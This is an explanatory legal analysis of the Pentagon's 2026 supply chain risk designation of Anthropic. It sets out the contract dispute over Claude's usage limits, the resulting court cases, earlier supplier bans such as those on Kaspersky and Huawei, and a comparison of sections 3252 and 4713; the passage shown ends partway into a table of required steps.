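# Statutory Authority for the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Designation of Anthropic

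## The dispute and Anthropic's claim that no statute authorizes the designation

In March 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War) designated the American artificial intelligence company Anthropic a supply chain risk. This designation is a formal finding by the Secretary that, broadly speaking, an adversary could use a supplier's products to sabotage or subvert a government system. It allows the Pentagon to exclude the supplier from certain purchases. Secretary Pete Hegseth invoked two procurement statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 (section 3252), which concerns the military's national security systems, and 41 U.S.C. 4713 (section 4713), which applies across the government. As of September 2026 Anthropic was the only American company to have received this designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S.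 Department of War*, a summary of one of the two resulting cases.

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, arguing among other things that Congress had never authorized the government's actions. Both cases are still pending. A federal district court in California held the section 3252 designation unlawful in August, but in September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one.

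### Claude in defense work and the usage limits

Anthropic's main product is Claude, a large language model that can write, analyze material and, with access to software tools, carry out tasks on its own. US intelligence and defense agencies have used it since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's August ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (the California court). The ruling sets out at length the facts that neither side disputes. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partner companies.

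The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency reviewed Anthropic for 18 months and then granted it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allowed it to support classified projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the California case, notes that Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar agreements with the same ceiling. By the time of the lawsuit, press reports described Claude as the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model and the only one on its classified systems.

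Throughout this period, the usage policy for Pentagon work prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, which the complaint describes as warfare without human oversight, or for mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only contract terms. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The policy was otherwise looser than the one for commercial customers, permitting analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

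The conflict began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept a clause allowing the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic says the Pentagon later extended this demand to every current and future deployment. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued a memorandum ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

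Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept the two usage limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them in emails with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. On autonomous warfare, Anthropic did not believe Claude was reliable enough, and a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address." If so, a promise to stay within the law would not have resolved the concern. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

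The Pentagon's objection was mainly about control. Michael later declared that at a meeting on December 4 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a usage limit. The California court described the same proposal as an offer to permit exceptions. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a supplier that agrees to waive a ban on request makes the ban more flexible but still requires the customer to ask.

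### The ultimatum, the two posts and the two letters

Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. The California court relied on an account of the meeting by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not contest. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but he said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses" (the complaint, quoting a Pentagon official, gives the time as 5:01). Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and prevent it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. Amodei answered publicly on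 February 26 that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Donald Trump announced on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology," with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out.

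Hegseth then posted on X at 5:14 p.m., about 15 minutes after the deadline. His message (the Hegseth post) contained two commands, and much of the later litigation depends on the distinction between them. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also declared, with immediate effect, that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." He wrote that Anthropic would continue serving the Pentagon for up to six months and that the decision was "final."

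Other agencies acted quickly. The General Services Administration, which runs central purchasing for the government, removed Anthropic from its AI platform and its main contract schedule. The Treasury, the Federal Housing Finance Agency and others announced that they were ending their use of Claude. According to the complaint, dozens of companies asked Anthropic what the orders required of them, and some asked whether they could terminate their contracts.

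Afterward, on March 2, Michael completed a four-page risk analysis (the Michael memorandum), on which the designation rests. Hegseth signed a formal determination the next day. Negotiations meanwhile continued, and on the morning of March 4 Michael emailed Amodei new contract language, writing, "I think we are very close here." At 8:48 that evening Anthropic received two letters from the Pentagon, both dated March 3.

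One letter invoked section 3252. It excluded Anthropic from procurements involving covered systems, the statute's term for national security systems such as those for intelligence, command and control, or weapons, and gave the company thirty days to appeal. The other invoked section 4713 and applied to a different class of purchases, which that statute calls covered procurements. Anthropic's *Petition for Review* (2026), which opened the D.C. Circuit case, describes this second letter as effective immediately and lasting until the Secretary changes or ends it in writing. Both letters found, in almost the same words, that Anthropic's products presented a supply chain risk, that using the statute was necessary to protect national security, and that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. In its complaint, Anthropic objects that the section 3252 letter never explained what the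 risk was.

On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. Anthropic went to court four days later.

### What the sentence in the complaint covers

Anthropic claims in the first paragraph of its complaint that "[n]o federal statute authorizes the actions taken here." The actions identified earlier in that paragraph are the President's post, both commands in the Hegseth post, and the letter confirming the designation. A later paragraph groups these with the steps that other agencies took in response to the President and calls them all the "Challenged Actions."

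The sentence therefore covers more than a dispute about one designation. Nobody suggests, for example, that section 3252 was the source of the President's order to the whole government, so an answer about that statute cannot settle whether the order was lawful. But the sentence does not cover the section 4713 letter. Anthropic says in a footnote that it raises no claim about that letter in California and will challenge it separately, because the law sends such challenges only to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic makes the matching claim in the petition, arguing that the Pentagon acted "in excess of statutory authority." A ruling that section 4713 permits a designation would defeat the wider claim that no statute permitted the Pentagon to designate Anthropic, although it would not strictly contradict the sentence in the complaint.

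Anthropic accepted in its complaint that the government does not have to use its products, and the California court likewise treated the Pentagon's freedom to choose its AI vendor as undisputed. Anthropic objected to everything the government did beyond declining to use its products. It argued in the complaint that section 3252 "does not provide the government a remedy for failed contract negotiations."

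### Why an agency needs a statute

A federal agency can act only on authority that Congress has granted by statute or, less often, that the Constitution gives to the President. An official who orders something without either has acted *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers," even if the order is sensible. This is seldom a problem for everyday buying, because general procurement law already allows agencies to choose among suppliers and end contracts. An agency needs a more specific power to shut a company out of future competitions or to tell other companies whom they may deal with.

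Most challenges of this sort run through the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general statute on how federal agencies act and how courts review them. It tells courts to "hold unlawful and set aside" a final agency action on several grounds, three of which matter most to the statutory dispute:

- **Authority.** The agency went beyond what the statute allows.
- **Procedure.** The agency skipped a step that the law requires.
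- **Reasons.** The action was "arbitrary" or "capricious." Under a test from the Supreme Court's *State Farm* decision of 1983, an agency must show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made.

A court that sets an action aside cancels its legal effect and can also forbid officials to enforce it. The court does not remake the decision itself, and judges give the executive considerable deference on national security. The APA does not apply to the President's own acts, so Anthropic challenged the President's post as ultra vires and unconstitutional. Anthropic petitioned for review of the section 4713 letter under a separate provision, 41 U.S.C. 1327(b), on much the same grounds as it pleaded under the APA.

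### Contractors, subcontractors and the ordinary ways to bar them

A prime contractor contracts directly with the government, while a subcontractor supplies the prime contractor or another subcontractor and has no contract with the government for that work. Anthropic was a prime contractor under the July 2025 agreement and a subcontractor when other companies built Claude into products for the Pentagon. To keep Claude out of a system, the Pentagon must be able to block both kinds of sale. The two statutes allow this through "covered procurement actions," which include excluding a source and telling a contractor to exclude a subcontractor.

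Many dealings between companies fall outside both categories. For example, an aircraft manufacturer might sell jets to the Air Force and separately pay for Claude to help its staff with marketing. Anthropic is not a subcontractor in the second transaction, because nothing it provides goes into work for the government. But "any commercial activity" in the Hegseth post still covers that transaction.

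The ordinary ways to bar a contractor are suspension and debarment. Debarment excludes a company from government contracts for a set period because of serious misconduct or a serious failure to perform. Suspension excludes it temporarily while an investigation or legal proceeding is pending. Federal regulations require the agency to notify the company of the grounds and give it a chance to contest them, and they forbid using either measure as punishment. The Pentagon used neither against Anthropic. Section 3252 lacks these protections, and the California court supposed that Congress left them out because most hostile adversaries are foreign actors without due process rights. The statute relies instead on internal consultation, written findings and notice to Congress.

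### The questions inside the claim

Whether a statute authorized the designation involves three issues, which correspond roughly to the APA's grounds for setting aside agency action. The first is authority, which depends on whether the two statutes cover a US company with no evident tie to a foreign enemy, whether insisting on contract limits and publicly criticizing the customer amounts to the kind of threat they describe, and whether they permit a ban as wide as the one Hegseth announced. The second is procedure, meaning whether officials consulted the right people, made the required findings, considered milder measures and informed Congress in the proper order. The third is whether the evidence before Hegseth supported a finding that Anthropic's products put military systems at risk.

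If the statutes do not cover a company like Anthropic, or conduct like Anthropic's, no procedure or evidence could make the designation lawful. The Pentagon could in principle fix a defect in procedure or evidence by repeating the steps properly or assembling a better record, and then reach the same result. Anthropic's constitutional claims, that the government retaliated against its speech and denied it a fair process, are separate because a designation can comply fully with a statute and still violate the Constitution.

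The courts have answered these questions in stages. The dates below come from two Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse pages, its summary of the California case and *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which covers the D.C. Circuit case. Anthropic filed a second petition in the D.C. Circuit during the spring or early summer, and on June 24 the court joined it to the first. The Ninth Circuit hears appeals from California.

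| Date (2026) | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | California court | Grants Anthropic a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending final judgment, but delays its effect for seven days |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the section 4713 designation during the case; speeds up the schedule |
| April 27 | Ninth Circuit | Pauses the government's appeal against the injunction until the D.C. Circuit rules |
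| August 27 | California court | Rules for Anthropic on most claims; cancels the section 3252 designation, the Hegseth post's ban on commercial activity and other agencies' measures; rules for the government on the ultra vires claim and on some claims against individual agencies |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Denies both petitions by 2 to 1, leaving the section 4713 designation in place |

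## Supply chain laws used against Huawei, Kaspersky and other foreign firms

Before 2026, US bans on technology suppliers mostly targeted Chinese and Russian companies. The usual concern was that a rival government could use a supplier's products to spy on American networks or disable them, with or without the supplier's help. Since 2010, Congress and the executive branch have created several powers to address this risk, which differ mainly in how a company comes to be covered. Some laws name the company, others apply to companies with ties to a listed country or to China's military, and a few let an official exclude a supplier after finding that it poses a risk. An American company with no such ties can be covered only by a law based on a finding of risk, unless Congress passes a new law that names it.

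### Bans that name the company

Federal agencies once used antivirus software from Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow-based cybersecurity company. In 2017 officials and members of Congress began to worry about this. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, the D.C. Circuit's ruling on the resulting ban, Judge Tatel (2018) recounts the concerns a Homeland Security official described to Congress. According to the official, some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, and Russian law allowed the intelligence agencies to demand the company's help and to intercept communications crossing Russian networks. Antivirus software also needs broad access to the computers it protects, which makes it valuable to an attacker. Another witness explained that Russia could reach federal computers this way without Kaspersky's willing cooperation.

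In September 2017 the Acting Secretary of Homeland Security directed most federal agencies to begin removing Kaspersky-branded products within 90 days. She relied on a general power to protect federal systems from known or reasonably suspected security risks, and gave Kaspersky about two months to respond before a final decision. Congress went further that December. Section 1634 of the defense authorization act for 2018 bars every part of the federal government from using hardware, software or services that Kaspersky or its affiliates developed or provided, even in part. The ban has no end date and doesn't require an official to decide whether Kaspersky is dangerous.

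In 2018 Congress named five Chinese companies in section 889 of the defense authorization act for 2019: the telecommunications manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, along with Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. The law covers the last three companies' video surveillance and telecommunications equipment when it is used for security purposes. In *Huawei Technologies USA, Inc. v. United States of America* (2020), Judge Mazzant of a federal court in Texas traces the concern about Huawei and ZTE to a 2012 House Intelligence Committee report. The committee concluded that the two companies "cannot be trusted to be free of foreign state influence," although it did not explicitly find that they had done anything wrong.

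Section 889 bars agencies from buying systems or services in which the named companies' equipment is a substantial or essential component or a critical technology. Agencies also may not spend federal loan or grant money on such systems or services, or contract with companies that use them. The law exempts telecommunications equipment that cannot route or inspect users' data traffic, and it allows agency heads to grant temporary waivers.

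Section 889's ban on contracting with companies that use Huawei equipment is unusually broad. A company can lose federal work because of Huawei equipment in its own network, even if it has never supplied that equipment to the government. But section 889 does not stop that company from doing other business with Huawei, such as selling it components. The Hegseth post, which barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, therefore went further than Congress's restriction on Huawei.

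The Secretary of Defense can also extend Section 889 to equipment and services from other companies if he reasonably believes they are owned or controlled by the Chinese government, or "otherwise connected to" it. He must consult the Director of National Intelligence or the FBI Director to do so. A similar clause in the 2018 act, which protects nuclear command systems and homeland missile defense, covers Russia as well as China. The word "connected" gives the Secretary broad discretion, but he still has to identify a foreign government to which the company is connected.

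### The argument that Congress had punished a named company

Kaspersky and Huawei each sued, arguing mainly that Congress had punished them without a trial. The Constitution forbids such laws, known as "bills of attainder." The term originally meant an act of Parliament that sentenced a named person to death, but American courts have extended the prohibition to lesser punishments, including banishment, confiscation of property and exclusion from a profession. A challenger has to show that the law both singles it out and punishes it. In both cases the government accepted that Congress had singled the company out, so the dispute was over whether the law punished it.

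Courts use three tests to tell a punishment from an ordinary burden. The most important compares the burden with the law's stated purpose. If the burden is far out of proportion to that purpose, a court may infer that the legislature actually meant to punish. Courts also consider whether the burden resembles historical punishments and whether the legislative record shows an intent to punish.

The D.C. Circuit ruled against Kaspersky in November 2018. Judge Tatel found the ban "prophylactic, not punitive," because removing a risky product is a conventional response to a security risk. He emphasized that the ban covered only the government's own use and left everyone else free to buy from Kaspersky. Under the ruling, Congress did not have to wait for proof that the software had caused harm. It could also ban Kaspersky alone, even though other software companies operated in Russia, because experts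 had warned specifically about Kaspersky and Congress may deal with the most urgent threat first.

Kaspersky had suggested that Congress could have relied on debarment instead. Tatel answered that Kaspersky would have lost its future federal sales under debarment too, but its software would have stayed on government computers. Debarment would also have let existing contracts continue and would not have fully kept Kaspersky's products out of other contractors' work. This reasoning helps the Pentagon in the Anthropic dispute, where the California court cited the same debarment rule on subcontracts as a possible milder measure.

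The court also rejected Kaspersky's comparison with historical punishments. Kaspersky complained that Congress had branded it as disloyal, as earlier legislatures had branded former Confederates and communists. The court thought that being branded disloyal matters mainly to human beings, who have neighbors, families and usually a single country, while a corporation's reputation is a commercial asset. It considered the ban to be "a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere."

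Kaspersky also challenged the earlier Homeland Security directive under the APA, but the courts never decided whether it was lawful. Section 1634 covered more products and more agencies, so canceling the directive would not have restored any of Kaspersky's business. The company therefore lacked standing, which requires that a court be able to remedy the plaintiff's injury.

Huawei lost in February 2020, largely for the same reasons. Judge Mazzant found section 889 "remarkably similar" to the Kaspersky ban. Section 889 was broader because it restricted contractors and grant money, but narrower because it covered only certain equipment and uses. Huawei proposed security testing as a less severe alternative, but the judge relied on the House committee's view that testing could create a false sense of security, given the complexity of telecommunications networks.

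Huawei's evidence of hostile motives included one senator's statement that the only fitting punishment was to give the company "the death penalty" by putting it out of business in the United States. Mazzant called such remarks concerning, but held that statements by a few legislators did not establish what Congress as a whole intended. Years of reports about the security risk suggested a motive other than punishment, and the law did not ban Huawei from the American market.

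The court rejected two more of Huawei's arguments. Huawei claimed that the law took away its contracts and its chance to bid for new ones without due process. The court replied that federal contracting is a privilege and that the law was rationally related to a legitimate purpose. Huawei also argued that Congress had done the work of judges and executive officials by deciding facts about one company. In its complaint, Huawei pointed out that officials could change their minds about other suppliers, while Huawei would stay banned even if officials found that it had no connection to the Chinese government. Mazzant held that a law about a particular company is still legislation and that Congress may investigate before it legislates.

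These rulings offer the Pentagon only limited support against Anthropic. They show that courts give the government considerable latitude to remove a suspect supplier before any harm occurs. But in both cases Congress had imposed the ban itself, so the courts did not need to decide whether an official had statutory authority for it, which is what Anthropic disputes. The theory of risk also differed. If the Russian government can break in through a company's software, that company's own intentions hardly matter. No foreign government is behind Anthropic, so the Pentagon had to argue that Anthropic itself might do the damage.

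### Foreign adversaries and Chinese military companies

The Commerce Department's technology supply chain rules, which grew out of an executive order that President Trump issued in 2019, do not name companies in advance. The Secretary of Commerce can block a transaction in information or communications technology, or attach conditions to it, if the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk and the technology comes from someone who is owned, controlled or directed by a "foreign adversary" or subject to its jurisdiction. Reuters (2026), citing Anthropic's lawsuit, reports that the Trump administration has defined the adversaries in executive orders as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela.

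The Commerce Department's supply chain rules can cover private sales as well as government purchases. In June 2024 the department used them to bar Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States or providing updates to American customers. The ban ended private buyers' freedom to purchase the software, which the D.C. Circuit had emphasized in 2018. Incorporation in the United States does not exempt a company, since the ban applied to Kaspersky's American subsidiary, a Massachusetts corporation. But the rules do not cover a company, however risky its products, unless a foreign adversary owns, controls or directs it or has jurisdiction over it.

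Section 1260H of the defense authorization act for 2021 requires the Pentagon to publish an annual list of "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. A company qualifies if the Chinese military owns or controls it, if it acts on the military's behalf, or if it contributes to "military-civil fusion," China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces.

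At first, a listing mainly harmed a company's reputation. Congress later added purchasing bans that bar the Pentagon from contracting with listed companies from June 30, 2026. A year later, the Pentagon must also stop buying many goods and services that include theirs, even from other suppliers. The Pentagon decides which companies to list, but it must find a link to China's military or defense industry. Anthropic could not be listed on the facts that either side has put forward. In a 2026 case about the Chinese company Hesai, the D.C. Circuit applied the constitutional requirement of advance notice to such listings.

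### Exclusion on a finding of risk

Section 3252 began as section 806 of the defense authorization act for 2011. According to the California court, Congress was concerned that "the globalization of the information technology industry" had left the Pentagon's systems open to attack. In 2012 the Pentagon issued instructions that described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements." Congress and the Pentagon plainly had foreign threats in mind. But the statute mentions no country and refers to an "adversary" without defining the word, which left the Pentagon room to try using it against an American company.

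FASCSA, the 2018 act that contains section 4713, created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that investigates supply chain risks. The act provides two ways to exclude a supplier. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four technology trade groups filed on Anthropic's side in the D.C. Circuit, explains how they differ.

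Under 41 U.S.C. 1323, the Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of Homeland Security or the Director of National Intelligence can issue broad exclusion and removal orders. An exclusion order bars agencies from buying a product or buying from a source, and a removal order requires them to remove installed products. The official must first receive a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council, consider factors set by law, and give the supplier 30 days' notice and a chance to respond. Under section 4713, the head of any agency can exclude a supplier from one of that agency's purchases, or from a class of them, without a recommendation from the Council.

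The first public order under section 1323 came in September 2025. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued it against Acronis AG, which PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* describes as a Swiss-based cybersecurity company. According to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025), the order had taken effect on July 11 and has no end date. It excludes Acronis from contracts involving the intelligence community and from systems that handle sensitive compartmented information, a tightly restricted category of intelligence. Agencies must also remove Acronis products already on covered systems. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) adds that the order applies to all of the company's products and services and to its subsidiaries and affiliates.

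The order against Acronis, a Swiss company, is the best public evidence that a finding of risk can reach beyond companies based in rival states. But it is weak support for designating Anthropic. The order gives no reason for the exclusion, according to the National Law Review, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials suspected a link to a hostile government, a flaw in the software or something else. The order also followed FASCSA's more demanding procedure, and no court has ruled on whether it was justified.

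### Whether Anthropic is the first US company designated

The available evidence does not quite support the common claim that Anthropic is the first American company to be designated a supply chain risk. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), for example, calls the March letters "the first such designation ever applied to an American company" without qualification.

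Reuters searched legal databases and found that the government had never used section 3252 against a US company and that no court had tested the law. It could not identify any other company, American or foreign, that the Pentagon had publicly designated under that section. However, the statute does not require the Pentagon to publish designations, and sometimes lets it limit what it discloses about them. The Pentagon must notify certain congressional committees, so a few members and their staff could know of earlier cases that never became public. A search of court records would probably miss a designation that nobody challenged.

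There is less evidence about the use of section 4713. A May 2026 blog post from the Yale Journal on Regulation called the law "rarely used," which leaves open whether agencies had used it before. The Acronis order is not evidence either way, because it was issued under the act's other procedure.

Some legally American companies fell under supply chain bans years before Anthropic did. They include a Texas corporation that joined Huawei's lawsuit and the Massachusetts subsidiary that joined Kaspersky's. Those bans came from other laws, and they covered the two companies because their parents were foreign.

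Anthropic is the first company of any nationality publicly known to have received a section 3252 designation. It also appears to be the first US company publicly known to have received one under section 4713. The lack of known precedent does not make either designation unlawful, since a statute can cover a situation it has never been applied to, but it meant the Pentagon could not point the courts to an established practice of using these laws against domestic suppliers.

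### Which laws could apply to Anthropic

The Pentagon could not use the laws based on foreign ties because it did not claim that a foreign government owned, controlled or directed Anthropic. Among the powers based on risk, sections 3252 and 4713 allowed the Pentagon to act by itself. Homeland Security's directives do not cover national security systems, and an order under section 1323 would have required a recommendation from the Council.

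| Law | What makes a company a target | Who decides | What it bans | Could it reach a company with no foreign ties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1634 (Kaspersky) | Congress named it, along with its affiliates | Congress | All federal use of its products and services | No, unless Congress passed a similar law naming it |
| Section 889 (Huawei, ZTE and others) | Congress named it, or it has a connection to the Chinese government | Congress; the Secretary of Defense for additions | Federal purchases of covered equipment, contracts with companies that use it, and loan or grant spending on it | No |
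| Commerce Department rules | Ownership, control, direction or jurisdiction by a foreign adversary, plus an unacceptable risk | Secretary of Commerce | Particular transactions, including private sales | No |
| Section 1260H | Ties to China's military or defense industry | The Pentagon | Pentagon contracts, with limits on indirect purchases from 2027 | No |
| Homeland Security directives | A known or reasonably suspected security risk | Secretary of Homeland Security | Use on most civilian agencies' systems | Possibly, but not for national security systems |
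| FASCSA orders (section 1323) | A finding of supply chain risk | Secretary of Defense, Secretary of Homeland Security or Director of National Intelligence, after a Council recommendation | Purchases and installed products across the systems under that official's authority | Possibly; the only order public by fall 2025 concerned a Swiss company |
| Section 4713 | A finding of supply chain risk | Head of the purchasing agency | Use of the supplier in covered procurements | Yes, according to the D.C. Circuit panel |
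| Section 3252 | A finding that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a covered system | Secretary of Defense, for Pentagon purchases | Use of the supplier in procurements for national security systems | Disputed; the California court held that Anthropic did not meet the definition |

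## The two statutes the Pentagon invoked

Sections 3252 and 4713 both let officials keep a supplier out of government purchases to reduce "supply chain risk," and they define that risk in similar terms. But Congress wrote them about eight years apart for different buyers, and several words differ. The most important difference is who might cause the harm, which is "an adversary" in section 3252 and "any person" in section 4713. A company could therefore in principle meet one definition and not the other. The California court ruled on the first definition and the D.C. Circuit on the second.

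### How section 3252 came about

In December 2009 the Secretary of Defense sent Congress a report, required by an earlier defense act, on the security of military technology. According to the U.S. Senate (2010) committee report on the defense authorization bill for 2011, he found that, besides the general risk from globalization, suppliers of systems or components could introduce counterfeit or malicious code and other defects. The committee concluded that the Secretary should have the authority to address this risk.

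The committee's bill allowed him, when buying sensitive systems, to set qualification requirements for suppliers, treat supply chain risk as a significant factor in judging bids, and exclude a particular source where necessary to avoid an unacceptable risk. The committee took its definition of supply chain risk from the Pentagon, including the word "adversary," and did not define it. Its description of the danger does not distinguish foreign companies from American ones.

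Industry groups, including the Professional Services Council and TechAmerica, a technology lobbying group, asked Congress to drop the power to exclude companies, as Nextgov reported in *Defense agencies should provide ways for industry to fix security issues* (2010). A security expert argued that the Pentagon should give manufacturers a chance to fix vulnerabilities, because the same flaws could affect other federal networks and commercial ones. Congress kept the power, and Section 3252 does not give manufacturers the right to fix vulnerabilities first, although officials must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

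The Pentagon added the new power to its purchasing rules in November 2013, through an interim rule (Federal Register, 2013) that applied to certain procurements related to national security systems. The power was temporary until 2018, when Congress made it permanent. According to the official explanation of that change, reproduced on the contracting website Wifcon, the Senate's proposal would also clarify the Secretary's ability to make department-wide determinations.

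### How section 4713 came about

By 2018 Congress was also worried about supply chain threats to civilian agencies. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report on the bill that became FASCSA, *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018* (2018), attributed the threat to "[h]ostile nation states and other bad actors." Most of its evidence concerned foreign governments. It discussed Kaspersky, Huawei and ZTE at length, and quoted FBI advice to check where a service provider is located and whether foreign law lets a government demand its data.

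The committee also considered threats that did not come from governments. It cited testimony by William Evanina, a senior counterintelligence official, that advanced technology was becoming available to "non-state actors" as well as to more countries. It also quoted an expert report warning that someone could modify products to make them fail or to enable "state or corporate espionage." This evidence does not show that the committee had an ordinary American supplier in mind.

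The committee's main complaint was that after the Kaspersky case exposed a threat to civilian agencies, the government responded with "disjointed efforts" instead of a common framework. The bill was meant to let agencies share what they knew about risky suppliers and act on it quickly. In an estimate printed with the report, the Congressional Budget Office noted that the Pentagon already had many of the proposed powers under the 2011 law. The office could not determine whether anyone had ever used them.

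Senators Claire McCaskill, a Democrat, and James Lankford, a Republican, sponsored the bill. Congress passed a revised version in December 2018 as part of the *SECURE Technology Act* (2018). Unlike the committee's version, the final text of section 4713 does not include a power to limit disclosure of the reasons for an exclusion, a power that section 3252 still contains. The final text also adds that an agency may not exclude an otherwise qualified supplier "based solely on the fact of foreign ownership."

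The committee's report does not explain why section 4713 refers to "any person" when the earlier law referred to "an adversary." Its section-by-section analysis only lists "supply chain risk" among the terms the bill defines. Anyone arguing about the difference therefore has to rely mostly on the text and general purpose of each law.

### Who may use each statute, and for which purchases

Section 3252 of the U.S. Code, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, gives the power to four officials: the Secretary of Defense and the Secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force. They can use it only for national security systems, which the statute calls "covered systems," and for "covered items of supply." A covered item of supply is information technology, such as a processor in a missile guidance system, that the government buys to include in a covered system and that could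 put the system at risk if someone tampered with it.

The head of any executive agency can use section 4713. The 2018 act expressly includes the Pentagon, the Coast Guard and NASA. Section 4713 applies to "covered articles," which fall into four groups:

- information technology, including every type of cloud computing service
- telecommunications equipment and services
- the processing of information that is unclassified but subject to federal handling controls
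- other hardware, software, devices, systems or services that include some information technology, even incidentally

A covered article does not have to be part of a national security system. For example, an AI model that helps Pentagon staff draft routine correspondence on an unclassified office network is a covered article. But section 3252 does not apply to its purchase unless the network is a national security system.

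### The definitions, element by element

Each definition has four elements: an actor, an act, a target, and a harmful purpose or effect.

| Element | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Act | To "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | To "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
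| Target | Any of eight aspects of a covered system, from its design and manufacturing to its operation and maintenance | The same eight aspects of covered articles, plus their disposition and retirement |
| Purpose or effect | "so as to surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's use, operation or function | "so as to surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the articles' use, operation or function, or information that they store or transmit |

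Section 3252 does not define "adversary," and the parties dispute whether the word can include an American company. The other statute uses "any person" instead, and in federal statutes "person" ordinarily includes companies. Neither definition requires whoever poses the risk to be the supplier. Both would cover the risk that a hostile government could secretly alter an honest company's products on their way to the Pentagon, and officials could exclude that company without accusing it of anything.

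Both statutes list sabotage and the malicious introduction of an unwanted function, then end with a broader verb, which is "manipulate" in section 4713 and "subvert" in the other statute. To "subvert" something usually means to undermine or corrupt it. "Manipulate" can mean that too, but it can also mean simply to control or alter, so section 4713 could be broader. But "otherwise" ties each verb to the acts listed before it, which gives some reason to limit both to conduct resembling sabotage. "Maliciously" is attached only to introducing an unwanted function, so it is also unclear whether the remaining acts require bad intent. One of the main disputes in the litigation is whether a supplier's contract limits could lead to any of these acts.

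Section 4713 also lists data extraction as a separate act and covers products through the end of their life. Together, these additions clearly cover someone who recovers files from a discarded government hard drive. Section 3252 covers surveillance of a working system but mentions neither data extraction nor disposal.

The last element differs in a similar way. "Degrading" a system means making it work less well, but someone can manipulate a product without making it perform worse. Section 4713 also protects the information on a product, so it covers secret changes to stored records even if the product runs normally. In both statutes, "so as to" leaves some doubt about whether the actor must intend the harm or only cause it.

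Both definitions concern a risk that someone "may" act, so officials need not prove that anyone has already tampered with a product. Neither definition specifies how likely the tampering must be. Section 4713's procedure partly addresses this by requiring two senior officials to find a "significant" risk. Section 3252 had a similar requirement until Congress removed it in December 2024.

### What officials may do after finding a risk

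Neither statute mentions "designating" a company. Each authorizes covered procurement actions, and the written finding that people call a designation is a condition for taking them. Both statutes allow three kinds of action:

- excluding a source that fails qualification standards meant to reduce supply chain risk
- excluding a source whose rating for supply chain risk is unacceptable when the agency compares proposals for a contract or order
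- refusing to let a contractor use a particular subcontractor, or directing the contractor not to consider it

Section 4713 adds a fourth power: an agency may decide, on supply chain grounds, that a company is not a "responsible source," which is the general test of whether a company is fit to receive a federal contract. The statutes also differ slightly in the power they give over subcontractors. Section 3252 lets officials direct "a contractor for a covered system" to exclude a company, while section 4713 refers to "a contractor."

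Both statutes require the action to take place during a "covered procurement." The term includes competitions in which the specifications or the criteria for judging bids address supply chain risk, as well as orders and other actions under contracts that already contain a clause on supply chain risk. Section 4713 adds competitions in which the agency considers supply chain risk when deciding whether a bidder is responsible. It also lets the council that writes the government's common purchasing rules add further categories.

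These limits tie both powers to particular purchases. The parties disagree about how far an exclusion can extend beyond those purchases, especially to a contractor's private business.

### Steps required before an exclusion

| Step | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
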